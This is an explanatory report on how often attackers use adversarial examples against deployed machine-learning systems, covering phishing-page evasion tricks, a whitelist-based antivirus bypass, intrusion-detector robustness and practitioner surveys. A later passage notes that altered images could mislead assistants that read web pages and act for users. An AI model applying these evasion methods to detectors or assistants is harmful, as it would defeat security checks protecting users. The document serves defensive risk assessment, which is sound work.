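To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave them records from a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers for tasks such as recognising logos. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. These pages imitated the 40 websites that phishers targeted most.

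Two of the researchers searched the pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100. Most of the other pages, such as one with a company's new logo, were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

The 100 evasive pages used simple tricks that require no gradients, often more than one at a time. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the name on 16. Masking, which covers part of the logo or text, appeared on only three. Some pages had misspellings such as "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

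Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how anyone made a given page. Blurring, for example, could in principle come from an optimisation. Their sample would also miss strong attacks. An attacker with the detector's weights could keep altering a page until the detector classified it as safe with high confidence, and the analysts would never have seen that page. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that none of them use gradients.

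The same group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they said, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

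As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attacker using a model's gradients against a deployed system. Researchers have done it many times, sometimes against commercial products, but with permission or without intending harm. Forecasts that attacks on models would quickly become common have been inaccurate. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

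### When a simpler method is enough

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) rates white-box evasion as impractical for most attackers, because anyone with that much access probably has an easier way to do damage. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily alter the written diagnosis. Malware writers can buy or download "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents and already get past antivirus software.

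Even attackers who have a model's details may not need its gradients. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that people could install at home. Researchers reverse-engineered the product and found a list it used to avoid flagging harmless files. When they added text from that list to malicious files, the product accepted the files.

The rating depends partly on a broad definition of white-box access. Raff and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the system and has the training data, which would usually require a break-in. An attacker who can download the weights needs neither full knowledge of the system nor the training data. Raff and colleagues do make exceptions for models that companies ship to users and for companies that have already suffered a theft.

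Query counts and computing time are also poor measures of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant used 608, but the winners were two people who submitted their last attempt after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. Both relied on detailed knowledge of web pages.

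Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, similarly argued in 2022 that the optimisation in an adversarial attack takes relatively little effort. He expected criminals would spend most of their effort on a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern.

### Network intrusion detection

Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in an organisation's network traffic, are especially hard for attackers to access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, call white-box access to them "highly unrealistic" because these systems are internal and outsiders can't query them. An attacker also can't set each measurement freely. Sending more packets, for example, changes several measurements at once, and the traffic must still serve its purpose. Simple changes made without knowledge of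 the model are a more practical threat. elShehaby and Matrawy cite Apruzzese's group on whether anyone has used gradients in a real intrusion, and did not carry out a new search themselves.

The tests covered about 2,200 configurations of neural networks and gave the attacker white-box access as a worst case. Small networks were the most robust. With a large perturbation budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on a network with one hidden layer and 30 input features, but more than 50% of the time on deeper networks that used every feature, even when those networks had been trained on adversarial examples.

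elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of this resistance to gradient masking, since the activation function they recommend has a slope of zero for negative inputs. That is a reason for caution. All three of their attacks follow the gradient, so an adaptive attack might do much better. The small network could still be a sensible choice, because it was cheap to train and detected ordinary intrusions almost perfectly.

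### What practitioners report

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can access. White-box evasion requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of the 271 participants said that outsiders had both. When the researchers dropped the requirement for access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%.

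Limits on queries tended to be strict or absent. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 36.5% of participants allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most of the black-box attacks in the paper's comparison needed.

These figures describe attackers' access, not whether an attack would work, and they may understate that access. Of the participants, 48.1% had started from someone else's model and trained it further. An outsider might be able to download the original model and use it as a substitute, even if the finished one is private. The survey dates from mid-2023, and about a quarter of the participants left at least one question about access unanswered.

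Other surveys examined how much practitioners worry about attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) reports on 28 organisations that were asked which attack would affect them most. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" next to ordinary malware and fraudulent email. Apruzzese and colleagues list four more studies from 2021 and 2022 with similar findings. In one, a developer admitted never having thought about securing machine-learning systems. In another, researchers found that 41% of phone apps with machine learning had no protection for their models.

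Practitioners' low concern about attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low, because people who don't know about an attack won't look for it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise, and that universities still teach little about them. But this claim is about attacks in general, not gradient attacks in particular.

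### Weighing the cost of a defence

Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide whether a more robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

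z = A·p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using instead. If the ordinary model were 80% accurate, attacks would have to make up about 10.6% of all inputs to justify the average accuracy loss of 8.5 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison, and few systems are likely to face that many.

The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. A bank may recover money it lends by mistake to an honest customer, but not money that a criminal has moved abroad. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.12% of inputs. Both thresholds leave out the cost of training the robust model and overstate its benefit, since real robust models still fail under many attacks.

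### Reasons to take the threat seriously

The lack of confirmed cases may partly reflect how hard these attacks are to detect and prove. An altered image may look ordinary, and the system's records may show only a wrong answer. An attacker who works on a substitute model leaves no trail of queries. Proving that someone used gradients may require access to their computer or a confession, and a company that found proof might not publish it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore less reassuring, although it isn't evidence of hidden ones.

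Attacks have also become cheaper since most of these studies. The phishing data and the survey of access date from 2022 and 2023, and attackers can now download models only months behind the best closed ones. They can also generate attacks with free software, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which elShehaby and Matrawy used. Berlin objected that engineering is the expensive part, but one skilled person can do it once and sell the result to many others. AI models that write software probably lower the cost of engineering further.

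Attackers also have more to gain than before. Fooling a classifier that only labels photographs rarely benefits an attacker, but a robot that moves according to what its camera sees, or an assistant that reads a web page and then acts for its user, gives the attacker something to steal or break. One altered picture on a popular page could reach many such assistants. M-Attack-V2 already makes commercial chatbots misdescribe pictures, though making an assistant transfer money would take more than that.

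These arguments are stronger for some systems than for others. Gradient attacks seem most likely where the attacker can get the model or one of its components, can deliver an exact digital file, can try repeatedly and has no easier way to attack. A malware scanner on a home computer meets most of these conditions, while a system that reads stop signs meets few of them.

### What a risk assessment should report

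To judge the danger of a white-box attack with a visual penalty, a reader needs several facts besides its 95% success rate. An assessment of the stop-sign attack might set them out as follows. All the entries are invented.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Access | We used the maker's own weights, which are not public. With two public substitutes, success fell from 95% to 20%. |
| Delivery | We printed stickers and photographed them from 15 positions in dry weather. |
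| Visibility | We penalised colour difference and tried 12 penalty weights. Of 30 drivers who passed the sign, 4 noticed the stickers. |
| Whole system | The car displayed the wrong sign on 3 of 40 approaches. It never changed speed. |
| Effort | Two specialists worked for six weeks and spent $4,000. |
| Simpler method | A bag over the sign hid it on 40 of 40 approaches and took a minute to fit. |
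| Harm | A driver who relied on the display could enter the junction without stopping. |

For the access entry, Apruzzese and colleagues advise against terms such as "white-box", because researchers use them in different ways. They prefer to state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each component, and whether the attacker can only read it or also change it. The assessor should also explain how a real attacker would get that access, because weights that anyone can download should be judged differently from weights that only a few employees can copy.

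A computed distance is a poor guide to how visible a change is unless the reader knows who would see the input and for how long. A driver has a second or two, while a content moderator may have a minute. If no person sees the input, a penalty on distance may only weaken the attack, so the assessment should include a version without it.

Results for the whole system should include the number of attempts and a separate success rate for each condition. RP2 worked 56.8% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time on the stretch of road that largely decided the outcome. In their 2025 version, Raff and colleagues note that there is no ready-made benchmark for testing entire systems, so most assessors will have to build their own test. Assessors who can test only the model should say so beside the success rate.

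Comparing an attack with a simpler method is easy, but papers often leave this out. The simpler method could be a random patch, a blurred logo or a covered sign, depending on the attacker's goal. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that 27% never mentioned cost. Only three gave a figure in money, and none measured human effort. They suggest using the time spent writing the attack's code as a rough measure of effort.

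An assessor who can't estimate how many people would attempt the attack should omit that number and state the result conditionally, such as "if someone tries this on 100 cars, we expect it to work on about 8". The assessor should also record the software version and the test date, because an update to the car or a newly published model could change most of the entries in the assessment.
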